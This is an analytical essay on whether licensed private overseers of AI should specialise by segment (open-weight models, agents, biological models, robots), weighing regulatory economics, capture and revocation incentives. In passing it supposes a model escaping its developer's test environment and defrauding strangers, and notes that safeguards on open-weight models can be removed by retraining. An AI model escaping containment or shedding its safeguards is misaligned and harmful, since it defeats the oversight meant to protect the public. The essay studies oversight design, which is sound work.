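# Specialised or uniform oversight for open-weight models, AI agents, biological models and robots

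## The proposal for separate oversight bodies in separate AI markets

Governments oversee most risky industries through public agencies, which write rules, inspect firms and punish breaches. For artificial intelligence (AI), several scholars and policy researchers have proposed handing much of this work to private organisations that a government would license. Any such plan has to settle whether one general kind of overseer deals with every AI company or separate overseers each take a part of the market, such as robots or models that anyone can download.

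In April 2025, the American AI policy researcher Dean Ball proposed licensing several private bodies at once to oversee "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argued that competition among these bodies should hold down the cost and complexity of their rules and encourage experiments in how to oversee AI. He also thought that different kinds of AI company might want different overseers, and that the founders of new oversight bodies could carve out "niches" in a "governance marketplace".

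Ball names four candidates for separate treatment. Startups selling AI agents "based on heavily modified foundation models" may need their own private body (foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, could have "standards of their own", because an overseer has different practical options with them than with closed models. Robotics and biological foundation models, which Ball treats as markets still to develop, could have "dedicated governance organizations". He therefore suggests separate bodies for three of the four but, read literally, only separate standards for open-weight models. He hedges all of these suggestions with "perhaps" and "could", and offers no evidence for any of them.

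Ball had expressed the idea behind the passage a little earlier in *On Private Governance*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that the best rules will probably vary between industries, and even between uses of AI inside one organisation. OpenAI, part of the industry his plan would cover, has since hired him to lead a new policy team, as Dina reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (2026).

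### How Ball's scheme would work

Under the scheme, a developer submits to outside checks that the law does not otherwise require, and in return gets protection from some lawsuits.

1. A legislature, state or federal, creates a licensing authority: a commission that approves private overseers. Applicants must have technical and legal credibility and show that they are independent of the industry.
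2. A developer may ask one of the licensed overseers for a certificate. The overseer publishes technical standards for safety and security, and certifies developers that meet them.
3. The overseer audits each certified developer once a year.
4. A certified developer receives a safe harbour. If a customer misuses its model and injures someone, the victim cannot sue the developer in tort, the branch of law under which people claim compensation for wrongful injury.
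5. The safe harbour fails if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the overseer can withdraw it for non-compliance.
6. The licensing authority periodically audits the overseers and renews their licences. It can revoke the licence of an overseer that has been negligent, for instance by ignoring breaches.

Ball relies mainly on revocation to keep developers from flocking to the most lenient overseer. When an overseer loses its licence, every developer it certified loses the safe harbour, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid an overseer known to be lax, since it could lose its own protection because of another client's disaster. Ball concedes that revocation is blunt, and it is disputed whether it would stop competition from lowering standards.

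The safe harbour covers only harm from misuse by other people. If a model escaped from the developer's own test environment and began defrauding strangers, the victims could still sue. Developers would also remain liable under statutes such as civil rights and consumer protection law. Ball offers weaker versions too. Legislators could limit full protection to incidents below some size, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, courts might presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

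### The regulatory market it came from

Ball credits much of the design to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first released in December 2019, described a market in which private regulators compete to sell their services to AI companies. Clark and Hadfield developed the idea at length in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), published in the law journal *Jurimetrics*.

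In this model, the government sets the goals of regulation and leaves the method to private regulators. For self-driving cars, it might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might then require driving data from the car companies that are its clients and use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients and could suspend the licence of a regulator whose clients crashed too often. Car companies could switch regulators to save money or trouble. In principle, they could not escape the accident limit by switching, since every regulator has to meet it to keep its licence.

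Clark and Hadfield's plan differs from Ball's mainly in being compulsory. Companies must buy oversight, and although they may choose and switch providers, Clark and Hadfield wrote that "they would not have the option of remaining unregulated". *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) keeps this requirement and specifies penalties for a company that fails to engage a licensed regulator. Under Ball's plan, companies may opt out and face ordinary tort law instead. He considers this an advantage because private oversight then has to compete with the existing legal system for customers.

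Under compulsory purchase, the government has to define the boundaries of each market so that every company knows which kind of regulator to hire. Under Ball's voluntary scheme, a niche body can survive only if enough firms in its segment think the safe harbour is worth the cost of certification. A dangerous segment could therefore have no overseer if its firms do not fear being sued.

The two plans also divide the market differently. Hadfield and Clark divide it by domain, such as driving, banking and facial recognition in drones. Their most detailed example concerns the risk that frontier models help someone make a biological weapon. Developers of both open and closed models would have to hire a licensed red-teaming company, whose staff attack a model to see whether it can be made to do harm. The licensing authority would judge these companies by whether their work justifies high confidence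 that a model does not help non-state actors produce dangerous toxins. Oversight would therefore be specialised by type of harm, with no separate regulator for open-weight developers.

Hadfield and Clark also think it will be difficult to sustain competition among regulators if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, since each regulator needs several clients and a real risk of losing them. This limit applies directly to niches, and Ball does not say how many overseers each niche would have. If a niche has only one, that overseer has a small monopoly, and the gains he expects from competition mostly disappear. Revoking its licence would also leave its clients with no specialist to move to.

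Later proposals combine these features. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, describes a model in which government sets the outcomes, as Hadfield and Clark want, and companies opt in, as Ball wants. Fathom calls the licensed private overseers independent verification organisations (IVOs). *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published in AI Frontiers, would replace all these schemes with compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers lose their own money if they misjudge risks.

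A rival proposal would have a single overseer. An article on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, describes a self-regulatory organisation for AI that officials in the US executive branch have been considering. Its rules would have the force of law and bind every frontier developer. The American model for such a body is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates securities brokers under government supervision. Hadfield says her design differs from FINRA because FINRA has no competitor.

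### The four segments

**Open-weight models** are AI models that anyone can download, run and change, because their trained parameters, the numbers that determine their output, are public. Meta's Llama family is an example. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet.

**AI agents** are systems that plan and take actions with software tools, with limited human direction. This segment covers only agents built on models that someone else trained. Ball's example is Manus, a computer-using agent from the Chinese startup Monica AI, which ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. A company like Monica AI is a downstream modifier if it changes the models it uses.

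**Biological foundation models** learn mainly from DNA, RNA or protein data, and predict or design biological sequences or structures. Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, reads and writes DNA sequences.

**Robots** are machines that act in the physical world under the control of AI software. Customers can already buy the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree.

The four labels describe how a developer releases a model, what a system does, what data it learned from and whether it has a physical body, so one product can fit several. The Arc Institute publishes Evo 2's weights, so Evo 2 is both an open-weight model and a biological one. A laboratory could build an agent on top of it and connect the agent to a robot arm. Separate oversight bodies would need a rule for deciding which of them oversees such a product. If the developer decides, it can pick the category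 with the laxest rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage.

The value of the safe harbour would also differ greatly across the four segments. Some of Ball's remarks allow a rough estimate of these differences, though he does not make one himself.

Open-weight developers might gain the most from the proposal. Ball argues that any liability regime would in practice hold them liable however careful they were, because a closed developer can always add stronger safeguards. But they would also have the hardest time earning a certificate on ordinary terms, because they often cannot monitor how people use their models, and a malicious user can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. Ball writes in a footnote that "the resolution to this problem is unclear", and an overseer for open-weight models would have to address it first.

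A safe harbour for AI agents may protect the wrong company. Ball notes that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. If a firm had caused harm by using Manus, the easiest target would have been Anthropic, which supplied the underlying model, however small its part in the harm. The safe harbour is therefore worth a lot to the model's supplier, and perhaps less to the startup for which Ball imagines a dedicated overseer.

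Robot makers would benefit least from a shield against claims over customer misuse. If a robot drops a load on its owner's foot, the owner will probably claim that the product was defective, which the shield would not cover. The shield suits biological models better because deliberate misuse is the main fear there, but the harm from a serious biological incident could easily exceed any cap that legislators put on the shield.

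### Different tests, different rules, different bodies

A segment can be unusual without needing its own overseer. It may need different tests of whether a product is dangerous, different rules about legal duties, or a different body to write those rules and run those tests. Ball's passage does not separate standards from organisations, and neither does much of the later debate.

An evaluator can test a closed model by attacking it through the developer's service, as a customer would. For an open-weight model, the evaluator should also try to remove the safeguards by retraining it, since any attacker could do that at home. This is a strong reason for different tests. It is also some reason for different rules, because a duty to monitor users makes sense for a closed service but very little sense for a model that others have already downloaded. It is not yet a reason for a separate body, since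 one organisation could run both tests and enforce both sets of rules. The US Food and Drug Administration does roughly this, using different procedures for vaccines, pacemakers and food additives.

Nor do separate bodies imply separate rules. In Hadfield and Clark's market, several competing regulators all work towards one government target.

The case for a separate body therefore needs a further reason. A general overseer might be unable to recruit the right experts, or might neglect a small segment in favour of its largest clients. However, having several organisations would add running costs, lead to disputes over boundaries, and make it difficult to find enough clients for each.

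Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this:

- **Economic theory** can say when tailored rules should beat a uniform one, and what happens when firms choose their overseer. It depends on assumptions about costs and information that someone still has to check against the AI market.
- **Laboratory experiments** speak most directly to tests. An experiment can show that retraining removes a model's safeguards. It cannot show who should be responsible for checking.
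- **Surveys and incident reports** indicate where harm arises and which precautions developers already take. They help with rules, by showing what existing duties miss.
- **Field studies from other industries** are the best evidence on how overseers behave: whether specialists catch more, and what happens when the inspected firm pays the inspector. The doubt is always whether food plants or factories resemble AI companies closely enough.
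- **Laws and bills** record where legislators have already drawn distinctions. They show that a distinction is possible to write down, which is some way short of showing that it works.
- **The record of specialised AI bodies** is the only direct evidence on separate bodies. It has no clean comparison, since nobody can observe how a general body would have handled the same segment at the same time.

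*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Truth on the Market, 2026), a reply to a later post by Ball, criticises treating AI as one undivided thing. It describes AI as a layered system in which different interventions work in very different ways, and argues that lumping the layers together lets any risk justify sweeping oversight. The objection seems right for tests and rules, but it leaves open whether each layer should have its own institution.

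### Two tensions in Ball's paper

Ball writes in the introduction that the proposal is mainly for software development. It explicitly excludes self-driving cars, consumer and industrial robots, and autonomous drones because Ball considers existing legal frameworks "reasonably suited" to them. Ball repeats the point about tort law in a later section. Yet in the passage on niches, Ball names robotics as a market that could have a dedicated overseer.

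The two statements are consistent if Ball had in mind the AI models that control robots and meant to leave the machines themselves to existing law. He may also have been thinking of a later period, since he calls his conclusion about existing law tentative and describes robotics as a market that will develop over time. But the paper does not make either argument. The robotics niche has the weakest support of the four, because Ball gives a reason to think it unnecessary and none to think it useful. The suggestion could still be justified if existing safety law turns out to cover robots poorly.

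The other, deeper tension is over what an overseer should examine. Ball argues that frontier regulation should apply to companies and not to individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and new training methods keep making legal definitions outdated. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the case in detail using the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. The overseer would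 then examine everything relevant that the company does, including how it guards its secrets and whether an insider could sabotage its safety systems.

Separate oversight bodies would divide the market by product, which is difficult when one company sells several kinds. OpenAI, for example, sells access to closed models, released the gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025, and has sold agents, beginning with Operator, which could carry out tasks in a web browser. If each segment had its own body, OpenAI might need three certificates, and no overseer would have the view of the whole company that Ball thinks essential. If one of the three lost its licence, Ball's rules would remove the safe harbour from every company it covered. The rules do not settle whether OpenAI would lose protection for all its products or only for those that the overseer covered, so a failure in the oversight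 of open-weight models could expose it to lawsuits over its closed ones.

A partial answer is that niches are for smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and a spending threshold set to cover those would probably exclude an agent startup or a nonprofit biology laboratory. Overseers that examine the whole firm could then handle the largest companies, and niche bodies could handle everyone else. That would fit the text of both papers reasonably well. But two open-weight models with the same capabilities would come under different overseers because one developer was richer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that open weights pose a distinct problem.

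The alternative is to keep one overseer per company and let it apply a separate standard to each product line. OpenAI's overseer would use one set of tests for gpt-oss and another for Operator, perhaps borrowing both from specialists. This fits Ball's preference for regulating firms and achieves most of what he wanted from niches, though the segments would not have their own oversight bodies.

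## Economic theory of uniform and tailored rules

Separate standards take work to write and keep current, even if a single overseer applies them all. Economists have studied when this extra work is justified, mostly for local government or pollution. Kolstad (1987), in *Uniformity versus differentiation in regulating externalities*, examined a regulator's choice between requiring the same precautions from every source of an externality and requiring different precautions from each. Externalities are harms that an activity causes to people outside it.

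The best-known argument for tailoring is the decentralisation theorem, from the American economist Wallace Oates's 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. If towns want different amounts of a public good, such as street lighting, and a central government would give them all the same amount, people are better off when each town chooses for itself. *The New Dynamics of Fiscal Federalism* (2025) lists the conditions: people must differ in what they want, those with similar wishes must live in the same places, one town's choice must not affect its neighbours, and there must be no savings from providing the good on a large scale.

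The theorem would apply to AI only if segments need different levels of precaution, each product fits clearly into one segment, harm stays within the segment where it arises, and two rulebooks cost no more than one. The first condition is plausible, but the other three are doubtful, and most of the later theory is about what happens when they fail.

Oates assumed that a central government treats everyone alike, but a general AI overseer need not do so. His theorem therefore supports separate rules, and it supports separate bodies only if a general overseer cannot or will not tailor its rules.

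### What a second rulebook is worth

A small example shows the size of the trade-off. Its numbers are an illustration, and nobody has measured their equivalents for AI. Let s be the strictness of the rules, and suppose that the net benefit of strictness in segment i is

a_i·s − s²/2

The first term is the harm avoided, which grows steadily with strictness, and the second is the cost of compliance, which grows at an increasing rate. Net benefit peaks at s = a_i, where one more unit of strictness adds as much compliance cost as it avoids in harm. If a demanding segment has a = 10 and a lighter one has a = 4, the best single rule for both is s = 7.

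| | Demanding segment (a = 10) | Lighter segment (a = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Best strictness | 10 | 4 |
| Net benefit at the best strictness | 50 | 8 |
| Net benefit under a uniform rule of 7 | 45.5 | 3.5 |
| Loss from uniformity | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The uniform rule loses 9 in all, so a second rulebook is worth having only if its fixed cost, F, is below 9. That cost includes drafting and revising the rules and training assessors.

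The loss from a uniform rule grows with the square of the gap between the segments' best levels. If those levels were 8 and 6, a uniform rule of 7 would lose only 1, and a second rulebook costing 3 would be a waste. The size of the segments matters too. If the best levels were 10 and 4 but the lighter segment were a tenth as large as the demanding one, the best uniform rule would be about 9.5 and the total loss about 1.6. A small niche therefore needs a best level very different from the rest of the market's to justify its own rules, which is a problem for markets that Ball expects to develop only later.

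Banzhaf and Chupp (2010), in *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, show in a general model that the loss from the best uniform policy is proportional to the variance in benefits across jurisdictions, with more weight on places where polluters respond more to the price of pollution. They also simulated sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions from American power stations. An ideal regulator, setting each state's pollution price according to the harm done nationwide, would gain $59.7 billion over no control. The best uniform price would lose only 0.2% of that gain, or $114 million, even though the benefit of cutting pollution varied between states by a factor of 5.7. If each state set its own price, the loss would be 31.5%.

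Uniformity did so well partly because emissions responded little to price changes near the uniform price, so errors in the price did little damage. The states did badly because each ignored the pollution it sent across its borders. Banzhaf and Chupp's best case is a single regulator with tailored rules, and their worst is separate regulators that tailor rules only to the harms within their own borders. Separate AI regulators could repeat the states' mistake. An overseer of open-weight models might accept weak safeguards because the damage would appear elsewhere, for instance in an agent that a startup built on one of those models.

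Banzhaf and Chupp cite work by Dinan, Cropper and Portney on drinking water as a case where central rules may not be better. A town's choices about its water hardly affect its neighbours, and small water systems pay more per person to remove pollutants, so a uniform national rule could cost some households up to $774 a year. A warehouse robot is probably closer to the drinking water case, since its accidents mostly happen in the warehouse, while a model that anyone can download is closer to air pollution.

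### When firms choose their category

So far the example assumes that every firm follows the rules written for it. Suppose that a share q of the demanding segment manages to come under the lighter rulebook. A robot maker, for example, might sell its control software separately and ask for assessment as an agent developer. Each such firm operates at strictness 4 when 10 would be best. If the whole segment did this, the loss would be 18, so a share q loses 18q. Tailoring now pays only if

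F + 18q < 9

If the second rulebook costs F = 3, tailoring no longer yields a net benefit once the share of the demanding segment that escapes, q, reaches one third. Even if the second rulebook cost nothing, tailoring would yield no net benefit once q reached one half.

A larger difference between segments raises the break-even share towards one half but never past it. If the gap between the two best levels is d, the share is 1/2 − 2F/d². A wider gap also increases what firms save by switching to the lighter rulebook, so the segments with the best case for separate rules are also the ones where firms gain most from regulatory arbitrage. In the example, compliance costs 50 under the strict rulebook and 8 under the lighter one, so a firm that bears the whole cost saves 42 by switching.

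A regulator that expects some arbitrage can tighten the lighter rulebook. If half the demanding segment moves to the lighter rulebook, the best level for that rulebook is 6. With F = 3, the total loss is then exactly 9, the same as under a uniform rule. Tailoring therefore does no worse than a uniform rule as long as no more than half of the segment escapes, compared with a third without the tightening. However, the firms that belong in the lighter segment face rules 50% stricter than they should be.

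Firms can also leave a voluntary scheme such as Ball's, and a single certificate for every segment would tend to lose the firms it fitted worst. The example assumes that every firm complies with the uniform rule, so in that respect it makes uniformity look better than it would be. *The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* discusses a related choice under compulsory rules, where firms weigh the cost of compliance against the expected penalty. An agency could in principle relieve the firms for which a uniform standard makes least sense by enforcing it less strictly, but the paper argues that agencies tend to give more weight to the benefits of compliance than to its costs.

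### When the regulator has to guess

The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows what each segment needs. Fowlie and Muller (2019), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary across Sources*, show that tailoring pollution policy to local damage always improves welfare when the regulator has perfect information, but may not when damage and the cost of cutting pollution are uncertain. In a large American emissions trading programme, uniform trading could do better than tailored trading when cutting pollution cost more than expected. Under a pollution tax, tailoring still did better despite the unexpected costs, so the form of regulation matters as well as the amount of information.

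Suppose the regulator in the two-segment example has to estimate each segment's a separately, with independent errors of standard deviation σ. Two tailored rules then have an average loss of σ². A uniform rule based on the average of the two estimates has an average loss of 9 + σ²/2, where the error term is halved because the errors partly cancel. Even with F = 0, tailoring does better only if σ is below about 4.2. An error that large is roughly equal to the lighter segment's true a, but a regulator could easily make it in a market that barely exists yet.

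A legislature that does not know enough to write two rulebooks can instead write one vague obligation, such as reasonable care, and leave a court or agency to decide later what that means for a robot or an AI agent. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls this a standard. Under a rule, lawmakers settle the content before anyone acts. He treats the timing of that decision as separate from how finely the law distinguishes between cases, so a detailed law can be either a rule or a standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, restates this point.

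Rules cost more to write than standards but less to interpret and apply. Kaplow therefore favours rules when the same situation comes up often, because many people can use a rule once it is drafted. On that reasoning, there should be a written procedure for retraining attacks on open-weight models, since the same question arises with every release. A standard may be better for judging whether a laboratory took enough care with an unfamiliar combination of agent, biological model and robot arm.

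However, a standard would weaken Ball's offer, because developers would buy certification largely to know in advance that they had done enough. They could not know this if a court decided afterwards what counted as enough.

### Who tells the regulator what a segment needs

Regulators usually learn about an industry from the industry itself. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004) argue in *General and Specific Legal Rules* that this makes tailored rules less attractive than they appear, because when a rule covers only one activity, the people engaged in it have a strong incentive to lobby for a weak rule.

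In this model, each person runs one risky activity. An extra unit of care costs that person c and produces one unit of benefit, which everyone shares equally. The rule maker knows neither figure and believes what lobbyists claim. Lobbying has a fixed cost, so if each activity has its own rule, only the person who runs it lobbies, and always for less care. Under a single rule, anyone who lobbies for less care also loses protection from everyone else's activities. People therefore moderate their demands, and those with a low c may even lobby for more care.

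As the number of activities grows, the average advantage of the single rule approaches

c̄(1 − c̄) − var(c)

where c̄ is the average cost of care and var(c) is its variance. The first term is the gain from removing the bias towards laxity, provided that care is on average worth its cost. The second is the loss from treating different activities alike. Mahoney and Sanchirico also find that people spend less on lobbying under a single rule.

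The formula equals the average of c(1 − c), which is positive whenever every c lies between 0 and 1. So if more care would be worth its cost in every activity, the single rule is better however much the activities differ. Tailored rules can be better only if existing rules already require too much care in some activities. Mahoney and Sanchirico point out that politicians usually justify special regimes on the opposite ground, that the general rules are too lax.

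Of the four segments, this most supports a separate rule for open-weight models, because such a rule could spare their developers a general duty to monitor users. It gives much less support to separate rules where the complaint is that nobody is strict enough, as with the fear that biological models will help someone make a weapon.

The result rests on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that people benefit from everyone else's care. An agent startup gains little from strict rules for robots, so a single rule might not restrain its lobbying much. The second is that the rule maker believes what it is told, whereas a sceptical one could discount firms' claims. Mahoney and Sanchirico accept this but doubt that regulators will reliably do so, since some may enjoy being lobbied.

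### From separate rules to separate bodies

A specialised body might know enough to resist a misleading account from industry, but it might also hear only from that industry. Carrigan and Poole (2015) describe a similar trade-off in giving a regulator independence from politicians. Independence makes decisions more durable and encourages staff to develop deeper expertise, but it can reduce accountability and increase the risk of capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense.

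The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued in 1992 that an agency that regulates only one industry is especially prone to capture. It hears mainly from that industry, and its own importance depends on the industry's survival. An agency that regulates several industries hears from groups with conflicting interests, and none of them alone can threaten its existence. A private overseer serving a single niche would be even more vulnerable to capture, because its clients would also fund it. If most open-weight developers disliked a test, an overseer that served only them could lose nearly all its income by insisting on it. A general overseer would have other customers, though it might give way to the largest of them.

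The earlier example shows roughly how much capture would cancel the benefit of specialisation. If firms in the demanding segment persuaded their own body to settle for 7 when 10 was best, the loss there would be 4.5, the same as under the uniform rule, and the specialist body's running costs would add to it.

A specialised regulator can avoid capture by industry. *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010) identifies five neglected design features, beyond formal independence, that can protect agencies from one-sided interest groups. A broad remit does not guarantee protection from capture. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley told the US Senate's Judiciary Committee that the simple theory, in which industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, became much harder to defend after Congress passed economy-wide health and safety laws, such as the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments. Later, subtler theories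 still began from the fact that industry groups organise far more easily than the scattered public, an imbalance that a general AI overseer would also face.

Another line of theory appears to favour having more regulators. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, studied regulators who might hide what they know about a firm in exchange for a bribe. The government can prevent this by rewarding honesty with more than the bribe is worth, but this is expensive. If it splits the monitoring between two regulators, each has less discretion and less to offer the firm. Neither can be sure what the other has learned, so each must ask for a bribe small enough for the firm to accept in any circumstances. The government can then spend less to keep them honest. The result assumes that regulators keep to these safe offers rather than gamble on larger bribes.

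Laffont and Martimort's argument gives little support to niches, because it concerns dividing the oversight of one firm rather than dividing a market. If each segment had its own overseer, a company that made only robots would still face a single overseer, with as much favourable treatment to sell as before. The argument better supports having two organisations examine the same robot maker, one running the tests and the other checking the company's security. A general system could do this as easily as a specialised one.

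Even then, a second regulator can make allocation less efficient. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) shows this in a related model that compares one regulator with two that share authority over a firm and act in turn. Having two also reduced what the firm earned from knowing its own costs better than the government did, which is good for the public. Martimort attributes the existence of multiple regulators to governments' limited ability to commit to a policy, so this case for having two does not depend on differences between products.

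Separate terms may also take longer to agree. Harstad's *Uniform or Different Policies* analyses two countries or regions negotiating over the effects they have on each other. Each knows its own preferences and shows reluctance by stalling. Tailored policies and side payments fit local conditions better, but they also create conflict, which causes delay, so the parties are sometimes better off considering only uniform policies. If bodies for agents and open-weight models had to agree on who would police an open-weight agent, they could spend months on it. Such delay is a serious drawback because, as Ball himself observes, developers update their models almost weekly.

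### Products that belong in two categories

Some products, such as Evo 2, fit two segments without any attempt to evade the rules. In the example, the resulting harm depends on the product's best strictness. If that is 7, halfway between the two segments, either segment's rulebook produces a loss of 4.5 and the uniform rule produces none. On their own, such products rarely overturn the case for tailoring. To do so with F = 3 and no arbitrage, they would have to outnumber either original segment by a third.

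Products whose risks reinforce each other are more troubling. A biological model may contain dangerous knowledge, and open weights may let anyone remove the safeguards around it, so the combination could need stricter treatment than either feature alone. Suppose the best strictness for the combination is 13. For a group of such products as large as one of the segments, the loss is 4.5 under the strict rulebook, 18 under the uniform rule and 40.5 under the lighter rulebook.

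Much then depends on how the law assigns products that fit both categories:

- If the developer can choose the lighter rulebook, the loss is 40.5.
- If the stricter rulebook always applies, the loss falls to 4.5. But a harmless product that merely resembles a dangerous one may end up at 10 when it needs 4, and a group of those loses 18.
- If both bodies have authority, the firm faces two sets of demands. This is close to Martimort's case of two regulators over one firm, and it brings some of the protection against collusion that Laffont and Martimort describe.

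Joint authority can also lead to neglect, because each body may count only the harm it sees as its own, like the states in Banzhaf and Chupp's simulation, or assume that the other has dealt with the combination. A single overseer with two rulebooks avoids that problem more easily, although it still has to decide which rulebook applies.

### Assumptions that AI may break

The example treats too much strictness and too little as equally bad. For a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe, too little is surely worse. If every shortfall counts double, the best uniform rule rises to 8 and its total loss to 12, which strengthens the case for a second rulebook. But the loss from arbitrage also doubles, to 36q. With F = 3, tailoring stops being worthwhile once a quarter of the demanding segment escapes, compared with a third before. A higher chance of disaster therefore makes tailored rules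 more valuable, but also makes it more important to stop anyone from escaping them.

More seriously, all these calculations assume stable categories. American states have fixed borders and power stations do not move between them, but an AI company can move a product between segments by publishing its weights or connecting it to a robot. New training methods can also change which rules suit a whole segment while its legal definition stays the same.

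If the lighter segment's best strictness rose from 4 to 10 and its tailored rulebook stayed the same, the loss in that segment would be 18, compared with 4.5 under the old uniform rule of 7. If both segments drifted to 7, the uniform rule would fit them perfectly, while the two tailored rulebooks would produce a total loss of 9. The fixed cost F would also recur with each revision. How quickly categories go out of date may therefore matter more than how different the segments are today.

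Lawmakers could let an overseer redraw the categories without new legislation. That would shorten the time a rulebook stays wrong, but it would also give firms another chance to lobby each time the categories changed.

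## Models of competing private overseers

In a regulatory market, the overseers who apply the rules also need developers as paying clients. Competition for these clients could make oversight cheaper and more inventive, as Ball hopes. It could also tempt overseers to attract developers by being lenient, which economists call a race to the bottom.

Suppose two licensed overseers offer the same legal safe harbour, but one requires a month of testing and the other a week. A developer saves money by choosing the second, so the first has to shorten its tests or lose clients. The people a bad model might hurt have no say in which overseer the developer chooses.

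*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages carried top ratings until the housing market collapsed.

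### Collective revocation

Ball's safeguard against this is that all of an overseer's clients lose the safe harbour if it loses its licence. How much that worries a careful firm depends on the other clients. Suppose that each client has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that leads to revocation, and that these chances are independent. A careful firm that shares its overseer with three such clients then has a yearly chance of

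1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

of losing its protection through someone else's failure.

Whether a 6% risk of revocation would keep the firm away from an overseer that tests less depends on how long the firm would be without protection, and Ball does not say how quickly it could move to another overseer. If the safe harbour is worth $10 million a year to the firm and a new certificate takes three months, revocation costs it $2.5 million. At a 5.9% chance, that is an expected loss of about $147,000 a year, so the firm would still come out ahead with an overseer that saved it $200,000 a year by testing less. If a new certificate took a full year, the expected loss would be about $588,000, and the firm would go elsewhere. Ball's threat of revocation is therefore weakest when many other overseers can quickly take on stranded clients, which is also when overseers compete hardest for business.

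The licensing authority must also be willing to revoke an overseer's licence. Revocation would punish the overseer's careful clients along with the others, and the more careful clients it has, the more companies are likely to lobby against revocation. Ball intends the penalty to be so blunt that the authority uses it only for serious misconduct. But the authority might be unwilling to close an overseer with enough important clients, and developers who expected this would have little to fear from joining it.

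### When a niche has only one overseer

If a niche has only one overseer, a careful firm cannot switch to a stricter one. It can only accept that overseer or leave the scheme. Careful firms probably have the least to fear from lawsuits, so they may leave first, and the overseer would be left with the riskier firms.

Revocation is also a less credible threat here, since it would remove the safe harbour from a whole segment at once. The authority could make it more credible by allowing general overseers to certify firms in the segment. The specialist's clients could then move to another overseer, although the specialist would no longer be the only one serving the segment.

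Failures are also less likely to be independent inside a niche. Several agent startups may build on the same foundation model, and one new attack could defeat them all. With four independent clients, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 7.8%, and the chance of four is negligible. If a single shared flaw causes every failure, disasters happen in only 2% of years, but all four clients then fail together. Their overseer probably tested them all the same way and missed the flaw each time.

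Competition has an advantage if overseers design their tests independently. Suppose any set of tests has a 20% chance of missing a new kind of attack. If one overseer covers the whole segment, there is a 20% chance that every firm is exposed. If two overseers each cover half the firms, that chance falls to 4%, though the average number of exposed firms stays the same. The benefit disappears if both overseers buy their tests from the same laboratory.

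### How many overseers a small segment can support

An overseer needs staff, secure computers and tests before it can certify anyone. If these cost $2 million a year however many clients it has, and each firm in the segment will pay up to $500,000 a year for a certificate, the overseer needs at least four clients to break even. A segment of twelve firms could then support three overseers, a segment of six could support one, and a segment of three could not support any. If specialist equipment raised the cost to $3 million, the segment of twelve could support only two.

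An overseer that only breaks even would find it hard to refuse a certificate. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many existing assessors as small and therefore at risk of depending financially on the companies they evaluate. Having more clients would make an overseer less dependent on each one, but under Ball's rules it would also expose each client to more of the others' failures. The table keeps the 2% yearly chance and assumes that all clients pay the same fee.

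| Clients per overseer | Share of income from one client | Yearly chance that a careful client loses cover through the others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 25% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 16.6% |
| 20 | 5% | 31.9% |

A segment with only a few firms always has the first problem, and one with many firms faces a trade-off between the two. Collective revocation has this weakness even without niches, but niches make an acceptable compromise harder to find.

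Private oversight can draw on specialist skills without dividing the market by specialism. Kalkar and colleagues would license overseers for defined categories of work, so that a body approved to evaluate AI tutors in classrooms could not automatically assess cyberattack capabilities. Where no single organisation had enough expertise, they would allow a consortium or specialist subcontractors, with one lead organisation accountable for the result. A biology laboratory could then test biological models for several general overseers and spread its fixed costs across them.

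### What overseers should be paid for

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled the kind of regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who are doing better and occasionally try something new. The model has 50 private overseers and 50 AI companies. A government outside the game decides how to pay the overseers.

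1. Each overseer decides whether to invest in good testing. In the main example, one that invests has a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, and one that does not invest has no chance. Investing costs one unit of profit.
2. The companies observe this choice. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its overseer has invested.
3. The companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping precautions makes a company faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gains.
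4. If an overseer catches an unsafe company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one.

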